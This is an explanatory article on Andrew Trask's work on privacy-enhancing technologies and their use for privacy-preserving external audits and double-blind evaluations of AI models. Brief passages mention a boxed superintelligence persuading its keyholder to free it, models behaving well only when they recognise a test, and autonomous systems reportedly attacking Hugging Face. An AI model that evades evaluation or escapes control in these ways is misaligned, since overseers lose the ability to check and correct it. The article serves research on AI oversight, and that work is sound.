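# Andrew Trask on structured transparency and privacy-preserving oversight of AI

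## Who is Andrew Trask, and how did he come to work on private AI?

Andrew Trask is an artificial intelligence researcher who works on ways to learn from data, or to check an AI system, without seeing the data or the system. He founded and runs OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source privacy software, and he is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. In AI policy he is best known for structured transparency, which means arranging a flow of information so that each party learns only what the parties agreed. An outside inspector could then test a company's model without holding its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its code or its users' data. He has also proposed attribution-based control, under which users choose which data sources an AI answer relies on, and the owners of those sources choose which answers to support.

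Both ideas depend on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques for computing on data while limiting who can see the data or infer it from the result. The main ones came from separate fields, and Trask did not invent them. He has mostly worked on combining them, writing software that machine-learning researchers can use without training in cryptography, and arguing for ways to apply them.

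### From language research to locked data

Trask started in language research at Digital Reasoning, a text-analysis company in Nashville. In 2015 he co-wrote two papers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a neural network. Most methods at the time gave each spelling one list, so "duck" the bird and "duck" the verb shared it. The first paper's method, sense2vec, labelled each word with its part of speech and then learned a separate list for each labelled form. The other paper, *Modeling Order in Neural Word Embeddings at Scale*, added information about word order to embeddings and described training a network with 160 billion parameters, which was very large for 2015.

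The company's customers shaped his later direction more than the research did. In *Privacy Preserving AI*, a 2020 lecture at MIT, Trask recalled that Digital Reasoning searched investment banks' e-mail for insider trading. One bank could hold hundreds of millions of messages, so sensitive that hardly any of the company's data scientists could look at them to improve the system. When he began a doctorate at Oxford, his supervisor, Phil Blunsom, told him on the first day that everyone would want to work on models, but that the biggest jumps had followed new, large datasets. Hospitals held many of the datasets Trask wanted, such as those on dementia or diabetes, but could not release them. He opens the lecture with the question he drew from this, which is whether one can answer questions using data one cannot see.

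Trask also worked on topics other than privacy during his time at Oxford. Neural networks that learn to add small numbers often fail on large ones. "Neural Arithmetic Logic Units" (2018), which he wrote with colleagues at DeepMind, proposes a unit to address this weakness. The unit pushes its weights towards −1, 0 or 1, so that it adds and subtracts its inputs instead of rescaling them. A parallel path does the same with the inputs' logarithms, which turns addition into multiplication, and a learned gate selects between the paths.

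Andrew Trask was an Oxford PhD student in 2018 and 2019, according to O'Reilly's conference profile *Andrew Trask* and TWIML's podcast page *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Data Science with Andrew Trask*, respectively. Foresight Institute's *Andrew Trask*, online in 2026, lists him as OpenMined's founder and executive director and doesn't mention a doctorate. Speakers Associates' *Andrew Trask*, also from 2026, lists his post at DeepMind, and GovAI's *Andrew Trask* lists him as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

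### A network under lock and key

In March 2017 Trask, writing as iamtrask (2017), published "Building Safe A.I.", a tutorial on training a neural network whose weights stay encrypted. It relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data. Researchers had mostly used this to protect data, but Trask encrypted the network and left the training data readable.

The cipher he chose works on lists of whole numbers. Let x be the list to protect, S a secret grid of numbers (the key), w a large scaling factor and e a little random noise. Encryption finds a list c for which

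S·c = w·x + e.

Whoever holds S computes S·c, divides by w and rounds to the nearest whole number, which removes the noise. Adding two encrypted lists also adds the lists hidden inside them, because S·(c₁ + c₂) = w·(x₁ + x₂) + (e₁ + e₂). The noise adds up too, and after too many operations rounding can no longer remove it.

A neural network also needs functions that addition and multiplication cannot produce exactly, such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Trask replaced it with the first terms of its Taylor series, 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480, which is close to the sigmoid only near zero.

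Trask wanted to protect valuable models from theft and keep a superintelligence under human control. A company could train an encrypted model on other people's machines without anyone stealing it, because only the company would hold the secret key. It could send the model to one data owner, take it back, re-encrypt it under a new key and send it to the next, while each owner kept their own data. Encrypting the data instead would force all the owners to share a single key. The encrypted network's predictions also come out encrypted, so a human with the key decides whether to unlock one prediction, the whole network or nothing.

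The demonstration was far from either. The encrypted network trained on about two film reviews a second. The printed log stops after 1,042 reviews, about 4% of the set, with 75.6% classified correctly. iamtrask chose the cipher because it was easier to explain than the alternatives, and described it as "possibly less secure". The program also decrypted predictions during training to show progress, so the key was on the same machine as the network.

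A reader on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, raised a deeper problem with the safety argument in reply to *Building Safe A.I*. An encrypted network that answers questions is a boxed AI, and a superintelligence could probably talk the keyholder into letting it out. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because someone has to decrypt and read the answers to use them. The idea works much better as protection against theft, and Trask kept that part in his later work.

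### The sniffer dog

Three months later, in *Safe crime detection* (2017), Trask proposed using encrypted networks for surveillance that would invade only the privacy of criminals. He built a prototype on a set of spam e-mails.

He often explains the idea with the example of a sniffer dog. Airport staff look at everything in every bag to find out whether it holds something dangerous. A dog gives the answer in a single bit of information and keeps the rest of the contents private. OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) uses drug-sniffing dogs to illustrate a search with "almost no detectable tradeoff between privacy and security".

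N1 Analytics' *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 2)* (2017), which credits one of Trask's posts as its inspiration, works through the example of an encrypted spam filter. Alice trains the filter on 500 of her own e-mails, using counts of about 8,000 words. She encrypts the filter's weights and sends them to Bob. For each of his e-mails, Bob multiplies his word counts by the encrypted weights, adds up the results and returns an encrypted score. Alice decrypts the score and uses its sign to determine whether the e-mail is spam. Bob's e-mails never leave his computer, and he doesn't learn the filter or its results. The error rate is the same as without encryption.

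In *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption* (2020), Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues put a government agency in Alice's place and looked for messages supporting Islamic State. In their scenario, a citizen's device scores each message, the owner cannot switch the scoring off, and a high score counts as probable cause for a warrant. Accuracy ranged from 93.0% with 1,000 words in the model to about 95.5% with 7,000. One of their two ciphers used between 400 megabytes and 20 gigabytes of memory, depending on how much computation the encrypted numbers had to support.

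That level of accuracy is poor for rare crimes. If ten messages in a million are real threats and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the others, investigators would receive about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten true ones. Each alarm could lead them to read somebody's private messages.

The comparison with a dog also fails because a dog cannot read the letters in the suitcase. An agency, as Bowditch and colleagues concede, could slip into the encrypted model a function that copies out each message, and the phone's owner would have no way to notice. They assume that the agency does not want to do this. In the MIT lecture, Trask answers that the classifier should be open to audit, but encryption hides it from the people it scans. Someone they trust would have to inspect it first, and then show that the phones run the inspected version.

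Lawyers disagree about whether a search of this kind respects privacy even when it works. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), a law review article, defends such searches because they can clear many people whom ordinary investigation would have put under suspicion. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, objects to treating privacy as a matter of security alone. He argues that even if cryptographers could give governments access to encrypted data without weakening the system for everyone else, a privacy question would remain.

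### Splitting secrets and adding noise

By the time of the MIT lecture, Trask's favourite tool was secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Its simplest form is secret sharing. For example, two people might hold the private numbers 40 and 30 and do all arithmetic modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The owner of 40 picks a random number, 61, as the first share and calculates the second, 76, since 61 + 76 = 137 and 137 − 97 = 40. The owner of 30 splits it into 12 and 18.

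| | Share of 40 | Share of 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 61 | 12 | 73 |
| Server B | 76 | 18 | 94 |

The totals add up to 167, and subtracting 97 gives 70, the right answer. Neither server had access to an input. Server A's 61 is equally consistent with every possible secret from 0 to 96, so it reveals nothing on its own. But the two servers can recover the inputs if they compare shares.

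The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must communicate to multiply them, and the nonlinear functions in a neural network take even more work. Trask put the slowdown at 13 times for running a trained deep-learning model on two fast machines in the same cloud. Models can also be trained this way. *Private Image Analysis with MPC* (2017), a tutorial that thanks Trask and the OpenMined community, explains how to train a model on images while keeping both the images and the finished model hidden. Homomorphic encryption has also become faster since those first posts, and Google has released four applications built with its HEIR software, including a fraud detector and a recommendation model.

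Encrypted computation protects the inputs. It does not stop the answer from giving someone away: a hospital that publishes its number of cancer patients on Monday and again on Tuesday, after one new admission, has revealed that person's diagnosis. Differential privacy deals with this. It is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person, and people usually meet it by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and M the noisy procedure that answers a question. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

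Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, including a person can make any answer at most about 1.105 times as likely. The noise required depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the true answer. A simple count has a sensitivity of 1, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The standard deviation of that noise is √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1, which hardly matters in a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 20 useless.

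The lecture gives an older example from social science. Each person answering an embarrassing question flips a coin in secret. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. If 55% say yes, the true figure is about 60%, because the observed figure is the average of the true figure and the 50% expected from a fair coin. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" 75% of the time, compared with 25% for someone whose true answer is no. The ratio is three, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

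The ε values of repeated queries add up, so three queries at 0.1 use 0.3 in total. Trask therefore wants a budget for ε that an analyst may not exceed. Ideally, each person would set the budget for their own data, since two hospitals holding the same scan could otherwise each use a full budget on it. By the formula, ε = 0 lets through nothing, because the probability of any given answer must then be the same whatever the data. Trask's remark in the lecture that it lets through patterns shared by at least two people is therefore too loose.

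Federated learning trains a model where the data are held and sends back model updates instead of the data. Phones use it to improve next-word suggestions overnight. It is not private by itself, because a model can memorise its training data, so Trask recommends adding differential privacy.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor whose memory the computer's operator cannot read. The enclave can produce a signed report, called an attestation, of which software it is running. The phone scanner lacked this kind of proof. Anyone relying on an enclave has to trust the chip's maker. An enclave could host a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer does not see the questions and the evaluator does not see the model's weights.

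### PySyft and the classroom

Trask founded OpenMined in 2017. The early plan also involved a blockchain, according to Meetup's *Building Safe AI*, a notice for one of his talks. OpenMined's main product is PySyft, open-source software that runs approved code on data or models that the person who wrote the code cannot see. An early description called PySyft a *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*. The reading list below that description included a guide to building an encrypted model trained on unencrypted data, the subject of Trask's March post.

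By 2020 PySyft worked as an extension of PyTorch, the deep-learning framework that Facebook developed. A researcher could send numbers to a hospital's machine and receive a pointer, a stand-in that accepted ordinary PyTorch commands. The commands ran at the hospital, and each returned another pointer. Without restrictions, a researcher could use the command that fetches a result to take the raw data, so PySyft blocked such requests for private data unless the researcher specified an ε, and then added noise to match. The PyTorch team provided $250,000 in grants for developers working on the library.

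Trask's teaching brought many people to the project. His blog, *i am trask*, drew readers with tutorials such as one that builds a neural network in 11 lines of Python, and his book *Grokking Deep Learning* is a similarly hands-on introduction for beginners. He taught courses on Udacity, an online course provider, including a free one on private AI, and OpenMined later ran its own Private AI Series. He also explained the techniques on podcasts. OpenMined's community grew from over 3,000 people in 2018 to 18,000 in 2026, according to figures from O'Reilly and Speakers Associates.

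Institutions were slower to get involved. Trask told the MIT audience that OpenMined found very little interest in its first years, and that this changed only after the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, took effect in 2018. In early 2020 he still had no public pilot to point to, but he hoped to see the first ones that year.

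## What is structured transparency, and could it make AI developers answerable?

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and three colleagues, 2020) turns the idea behind the sniffer dog into a general theory. The theory starts from rules about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces the rules people set for it in advance. Secret ballots are an old example, because they let everyone learn the count without learning how a neighbour voted.

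Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the name "structured transparency". The paper's 2020 version has five authors, and another version, under a different title, lists nine, including Drexler. The theory builds on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. In her view, people care less about keeping information secret than about whether it flows in a way that suits the setting. A patient expects a doctor to share a diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Trask and his colleagues ask how to enforce a flow once its terms are clear. They don't try to decide which flows are right, because communities will disagree.

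### Three obstacles

The simplest is the copy problem: once an owner hands over a copy, nothing technical limits what the recipient does with it, although a court may punish misuse later. The bundling problem is that one fact is hard to share without others. A driving licence shows a barman the holder's address as well as their age. The holder could not just cut out the date of birth and show that, because nobody would believe it without the rest of the card.

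People often get around both problems by bringing in a third party, such as an auditor who reads everything and reports only the conclusion. This creates the recursive oversight problem. The auditor now knows more than anyone else, could misuse that knowledge, and so needs an overseer too.

Trask and colleagues argue that software can deal with bundling and recursive oversight. They accept that nothing fully solves the copy problem, so in their examples the owner keeps the only copy and others send calculations to it.

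### Five components

The theory breaks a well-controlled flow of information into five parts, which the authors explain by comparison with posting a letter.

| Component | What it guarantees | In a letter | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the information cannot read it | The envelope | Homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation, secure enclaves, federated learning |
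| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to the inputs | Leaving out sensitive details | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the inputs came from | The signature | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the agreed calculation ran | The wax seal | Zero-knowledge proofs, attestation |
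| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without those entitled to a say | A safe with a combination lock | Secure multi-party computation, with the shares spread among several parties |

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The barman could use one to confirm that a customer is over 18 without seeing a date of birth.

Privacy and verification usually conflict. A tax auditor, for example, cannot vouch for a company's accounts without reading them. The central claim of the 2020 paper is that cryptography eases this conflict. An auditor could run a test for signs of fraud and receive only the result, along with proof that the test ran correctly. In 2020, however, homomorphic encryption still needed heavy computation even for simple tasks, and multi-party computation needed less computation but many more messages. The field also lacked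 general-purpose software, according to the paper.

### From private data to AI audits

One of the paper's examples was already an audit of an algorithm. Banks keep their credit-scoring formulas secret, partly to stop customers from gaming them, so customers cannot tell whether the scores are fair. Under structured transparency, an outsider could test the formula for bias while the bank kept it secret.

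Trask also co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that same year with dozens of others, led by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI. The report lists ways for developers to make claims about their systems that outsiders can check, including privacy-preserving machine learning, third-party audits and secure hardware.

With only a small change, a method for studying data privately can be used to audit an AI model privately. A hospital can keep its scans and run a researcher's code on them, and an AI developer can likewise keep its model and run an auditor's code on it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), with Trask as fourth author, sets out this parallel. Publishing a model would also let anyone examine it, but the developer would lose trade secrets and the power to stop misuse, and its decision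 would create risks for everyone else. Letting auditors query the model over the internet avoids these problems but leaves the auditors open to the "edit problem", in which whoever holds the information alters it before passing it on.

Bluemke and colleagues describe several other uses. A developer could check that a therapy chatbot follows quality guidelines without reading the conversations. Staff could report accidents anonymously while proving where they work, which would help separate real incidents from fakes like the doctored screenshots of Microsoft's Bing Chat that spread on Twitter. The makers of an education app could check that a model had passed a test for use with children. Bluemke and colleagues want all of this to run on open standards, as the internet does, so that no single company owns the auditing system.

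OpenMined made the argument to the US government in its *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, addressed to the agency that advises the president on telecommunications. The response argues that auditors want "access to answers, not data". OpenMined promises auditors faster approval, and regulators oversight without the burden of handling sensitive records.

### The mental health study

Trask's November 2023 *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* gives the most ambitious example. A researcher in a New York apartment wants to know whether an AI system's behaviour correlates with mental health problems. The platform's logs are in Silicon Valley, and the health records are in Atlanta with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Neither the platform nor the CDC will let its records leave. Trask lists the techniques that would make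 the study possible, and the 2020 framework shows where each would fit.

The researcher writes code to count new diagnoses of depression among heavy and light users, and sends it to both institutions. Flow governance means the code runs only if both approve. Secret sharing can enforce this by preventing either institution from running a different calculation alone.

Each institution signs its dataset, which provides input verification. The researcher can check that the records came from the CDC and the platform and that they cover the right dates. But a signature doesn't prove that the records are complete, because before signing, a platform could delete logs that reflect badly on it.

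Secure multi-party computation then provides input privacy. It matches people across the two datasets and counts the diagnoses without either institution reading the other's records. The matching needs an identifier that both hold, such as an e-mail address. Trask doesn't discuss this step, and many health surveys are anonymous, so they may lack one. Output verification comes from a proof that the servers ran the approved code rather than a more lenient version.

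Differential privacy adds random noise to the published answer so that it reveals little about any one person. Suppose the groups have a million people each, with 60,000 new diagnoses among heavy users and 50,000 among light users. At ε = 0.1 per count, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 20, which is negligible compared with the difference of 10,000. Trask acknowledges that small platforms are harder to study this way, but says the most influential AI systems have huge numbers of users.

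Trask overstates his case when he writes that the researcher would learn "absolutely no other private information", because any useful answer reveals a little private information. The study would also show only a correlation, since unhappy people may use the platform more. He acknowledges that the technology was not yet robust or widely deployed, and that the CDC's data would first have to become available through it.

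### Who approves the question?

Trask told the Senate that these tools move the debate from whether to trust a researcher to "Should this question be answered?" Someone still has to decide that, and in the mental health study the platform can stop the work by withholding approval. It has the most reason to do so when the answer could hurt it.

Bluemke and colleagues propose sharing approval with third parties such as funders and groups that protect vulnerable people. Requiring every party to agree prevents misuse, but it also lets any of them, including the company, block a query. The company, a regulator and a university could instead each hold a share of the secrets, with any two able to run a query. The regulator and the university could then overrule the company. But with ordinary secret sharing, they could also combine their shares to read the data, so the company would have to trust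 them not to.

No cryptographic scheme can make a company take part, so the reply depends on law. In his statement, Trask points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which subjects very large platforms and search engines to outside scrutiny, and to American bills that would give auditors or researchers access. The rules for AI models are vaguer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute.

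Researchers also need legal protection. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties* lists three main risks of outside access: harm to the privacy of people in the data, harm to the developer's security and trade secrets, and lawsuits against researchers for violating copyright or terms of service. Structured transparency addresses only the first two. To address the third, some of the agency's commenters proposed a legal safe harbour.

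### Searching for unknown faults

Approved queries suit an auditor who already knows what to measure, but many serious faults turn up when someone reads through logs, notices something odd and investigates it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An auditor cannot determine that coverage by querying the model.

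Exploration also uses up the privacy budget. A hundred queries at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10, which guarantees hardly any privacy, since one person's data could then make some set of answers 22,000 times as likely. The budget matters only for questions about people's data, so an auditor who sends invented prompts to a model can explore for as long as the developer allows.

OpenMined would reply that cheap, safe access lets many more people ask questions. A hundred auditors with narrow questions may find faults that a few insiders miss, though each auditor has to suspect something first.

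A capable model may also recognise a test and behave well because it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals. Private auditing can allow this, since approved code can examine a model's weights as well as its answers. The auditor would still have to write that code without seeing the weights.

### The audited model and the deployed one

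A company could pass an audit with one model and then serve customers a different one. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public registry of audited models and their audit results. Input and output verification would then give customers cryptographic evidence that each answer came from a registered model.

For this to work, any change to the model has to trigger a new check. Developers adjust their models often, so the proposed network is meant to rerun audits quickly after small changes. The registry would also have to cover instructions and safety filters, because changing them can alter a system's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

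A registry would do little about models that a company uses only internally. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Companies would have to be required to register models before release, and someone would need the power to check that none was missing.

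### Ideal for whom?

Trask and colleagues raise another objection themselves. They describe the tools as "morally agnostic" and ask who an "ideal" flow of information is ideal for. Somebody could train an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption, add differential privacy, and still use the results to manipulate those people.

An audit can go wrong in the same way. A company that controls approvals could accept only questions whose answers make it look good, then publish those answers with valid proofs. This would mislead the public even though every answer was true.

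The replies to this are political. Trask and colleagues want regulators and campaigners to use the tools' existence as leverage, because a company can no longer claim to need a copy of its users' data once its service can run without one. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that groups of data owners bargain together and refuse access unless a developer shares information about safety and accidents. Either approach could give the public a say in the terms, but only if the group has something the developer cannot get elsewhere.

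### Assessors inside the company

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took a nearly opposite route, letting selected outsiders see a lot but restricting what they could publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Like Trask, Anthropic starts from the fact that some safety evidence would help malicious actors or competitors if it became public. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

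OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes company statements that these groups may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, depending on the task. METR can set its own priorities within one large training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

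Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week project. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may report which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

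Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. She said such interviews "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

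METR had broad access at Anthropic and drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A set of approved queries would be unlikely to produce this judgement, because it depends on a whole body of evidence.

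Outsiders, however, have to take much of the judgement on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR had the right to disclose this and did so. A British House of Commons committee then asked for the full report. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

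This is an example of the recursive oversight problem, since Parliament cannot check METR's work when METR checks Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, explains why someone might want to check METR. One of the evaluators in the Anthropic assessment was in talks with the company about a job, and any evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, which now assesses Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

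In private auditing, unlike embedded assessment, the auditor never holds the secrets, and anyone can check the proof that a stated calculation ran on stated data, even if they don't trust the auditor. Embedded assessors, however, can interview staff, follow up on surprises and judge whether a company's procedures work. Neither method gives outsiders access if the company refuses.

The two could work together. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. With Anthropic's agreement, Byrne's committee could have METR's calculation rerun on the hidden data and receive the figure with a proof that the arithmetic was correct, without seeing anything that would help a competitor. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the committee could not use a proof to choose between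 them.

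## What have trials of private auditing shown?

Trials since 2023 have shown that outsiders can get useful answers from data and models that companies keep private. But few of these trials protected real secrets, and companies could refuse any question they disliked. In the most ambitious trial, in 2026, two outside organisations tested a Google model with prompts that Google was not supposed to see, but they still had to trust Google more than they should have to in theory.

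### How a PySyft audit works

Dailymotion, a French video platform, let outside researchers study its recommendation algorithm in 2023. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe the steps:

1. Dailymotion loaded its records onto a secure server. They linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it.
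2. It gave the researchers mock data to write their code against. Mock data have the same structure as the real data but invented values.
3. The researchers proposed a question, which was whether the algorithm favours suggestive videos. They sent Dailymotion their code and an explanation of it.
4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and approved it.
5. The server ran the code on the real records and released the result to the researchers.

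The answer was that the algorithm does not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

Researchers can use mock data to check whether their code runs, but not whether it measures the right thing. If the mock tags are all lowercase and some real ones are not, a search for "news" will miss "News" without producing an error.

The owner's review matters most for security, because a careless reviewer could approve a line of code that copies private records into the result. Differential privacy adds noise to the result, which limits how much such a mistake can reveal. In the Dailymotion trial, the company set the privacy budget and PySyft enforced it automatically.

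### Early trials

The Dailymotion audit was part of the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. New Zealand and France set up the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, four outside researchers sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn. One gathered basic statistics from both platforms for the others to build on.

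These researchers worked with real private data, which few later trials used. But the only finding Beers and Toner report is about suggestive videos, not the extremist content that led to the coalition. The case study also concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. That was premature, since it says on the same page that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

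Twitter helped launch the initiative in 2022. Beers and Toner mention a collaboration at Twitter similar to Dailymotion's, but the British case study lists no deployment there, and neither source reports any findings from the collaboration. OpenMined has also worked with the UN PET Lab, where national statistics offices try out privacy technology. By early 2025, OpenMined was helping the American, Canadian and Italian statistics offices analyse their data jointly, and it had started a trial programme for researchers who want Reddit's data. Both projects are about sharing data more than auditing AI.

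EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, used PySyft to let an evaluator check whether a hidden collection of over 200,000 training documents contained information about dangerous germs. The partners chose influenza, RSV (a common respiratory virus), and the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* as relatively harmless stand-ins. The evaluator's code scored each document by how often a search term appeared in it, giving more weight to terms that were rare across the collection.

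The search worked well for "subtilis". Of the documents it returned, 79% were relevant, and it found 79% of the relevant ones. For "influenza" the figures were 21% and 57%, and for "RSV" they were 11% and 60%. EleutherAI points out that the aim was only to get a yes or no answer, for which one correct hit is enough. However, the partners could calculate these percentages only because they already knew which documents were relevant. A real auditor wouldn't know this, so if a search found nothing, it could mean either that the data contained no relevant documents or that the search had missed them.

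EleutherAI's staff inspected the results before releasing a summary. The evaluator could not confirm that the approved code had run on the promised data, and the partners left this problem for later work.

### A rehearsal with Anthropic

Secure enclaves can help with that problem, because an attestation identifies the code that is running. They also let auditors use confidential material of their own. In 2024 OpenMined tested one with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, though both sides used public material. Anthropic provided GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the institute provided five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers.

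Each organisation ran its own PySyft server. A third copy of PySyft ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support enclaves. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions, and both organisations read and approved the code. Their servers then sent the real model and questions to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

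Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, or about 4%. People spent the rest working out what to run and approving it.

The 4% is weak evidence about larger tests, since five questions to a small model would be quick on almost any machine. The 28 minutes also leave out the time each organisation took to authorise the pilot, for which Trask and colleagues give no figure. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Participants asked for a simpler sign that the result was secure, like the padlock that browsers show for encrypted websites.

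### The Gemini test

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model that has already seen the test questions to a student who has peeked at the exam, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

This can happen by accident. A company can read the prompts that evaluators send through its ordinary interface, and some may end up in training data even if the company has promised not to keep them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models they examined.

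Hiding the prompts does not prevent every kind of cheating. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the one that scored best. A developer could do the same with a secret test if it learned the scores.

AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of advanced AI. Miles Brundage announced it in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons develops. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its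 own private prompts to find out whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them itself. Google could not see the prompts or answers in either test, and neither tester could see the model's weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The AILuminate test ran on a machine in Google's cloud with one H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory.

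The claim to be first applies only to combining one organisation's proprietary language model with another's closed benchmark. MLCommons had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in one of Google's enclaves.

### How the two sides check each other

The protection begins with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to sign reports, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the machine starts up, each layer of software takes a fingerprint, or hash, of the next one before handing over control. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The signed list of hashes is the attestation.

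Before sending anything, the model's owner and the evaluator each ask the enclave for this report. Each request contains a new random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as current. The report also contains a key that the enclave has just created. Each side uses this key to set up an encrypted channel, so its files can go only to the enclave it checked.

A fingerprint is useful only if the evaluator knows which software it belongs to. The design therefore calls for public source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical file with the same fingerprint. Evaluators can do this themselves or leave it to someone they trust, and one honest person publishing a mismatch is enough to reveal that the software was swapped. The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer about it.

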